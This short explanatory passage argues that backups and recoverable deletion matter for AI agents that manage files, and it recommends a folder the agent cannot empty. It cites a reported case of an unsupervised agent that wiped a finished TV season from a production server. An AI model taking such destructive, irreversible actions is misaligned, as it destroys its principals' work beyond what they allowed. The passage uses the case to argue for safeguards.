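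Copies of files help only if someone has made them and the agent can't delete them too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, destroying months of work. An agent that cleans up files should therefore move them to a folder it can't empty, the software equivalent of the put-aside box.
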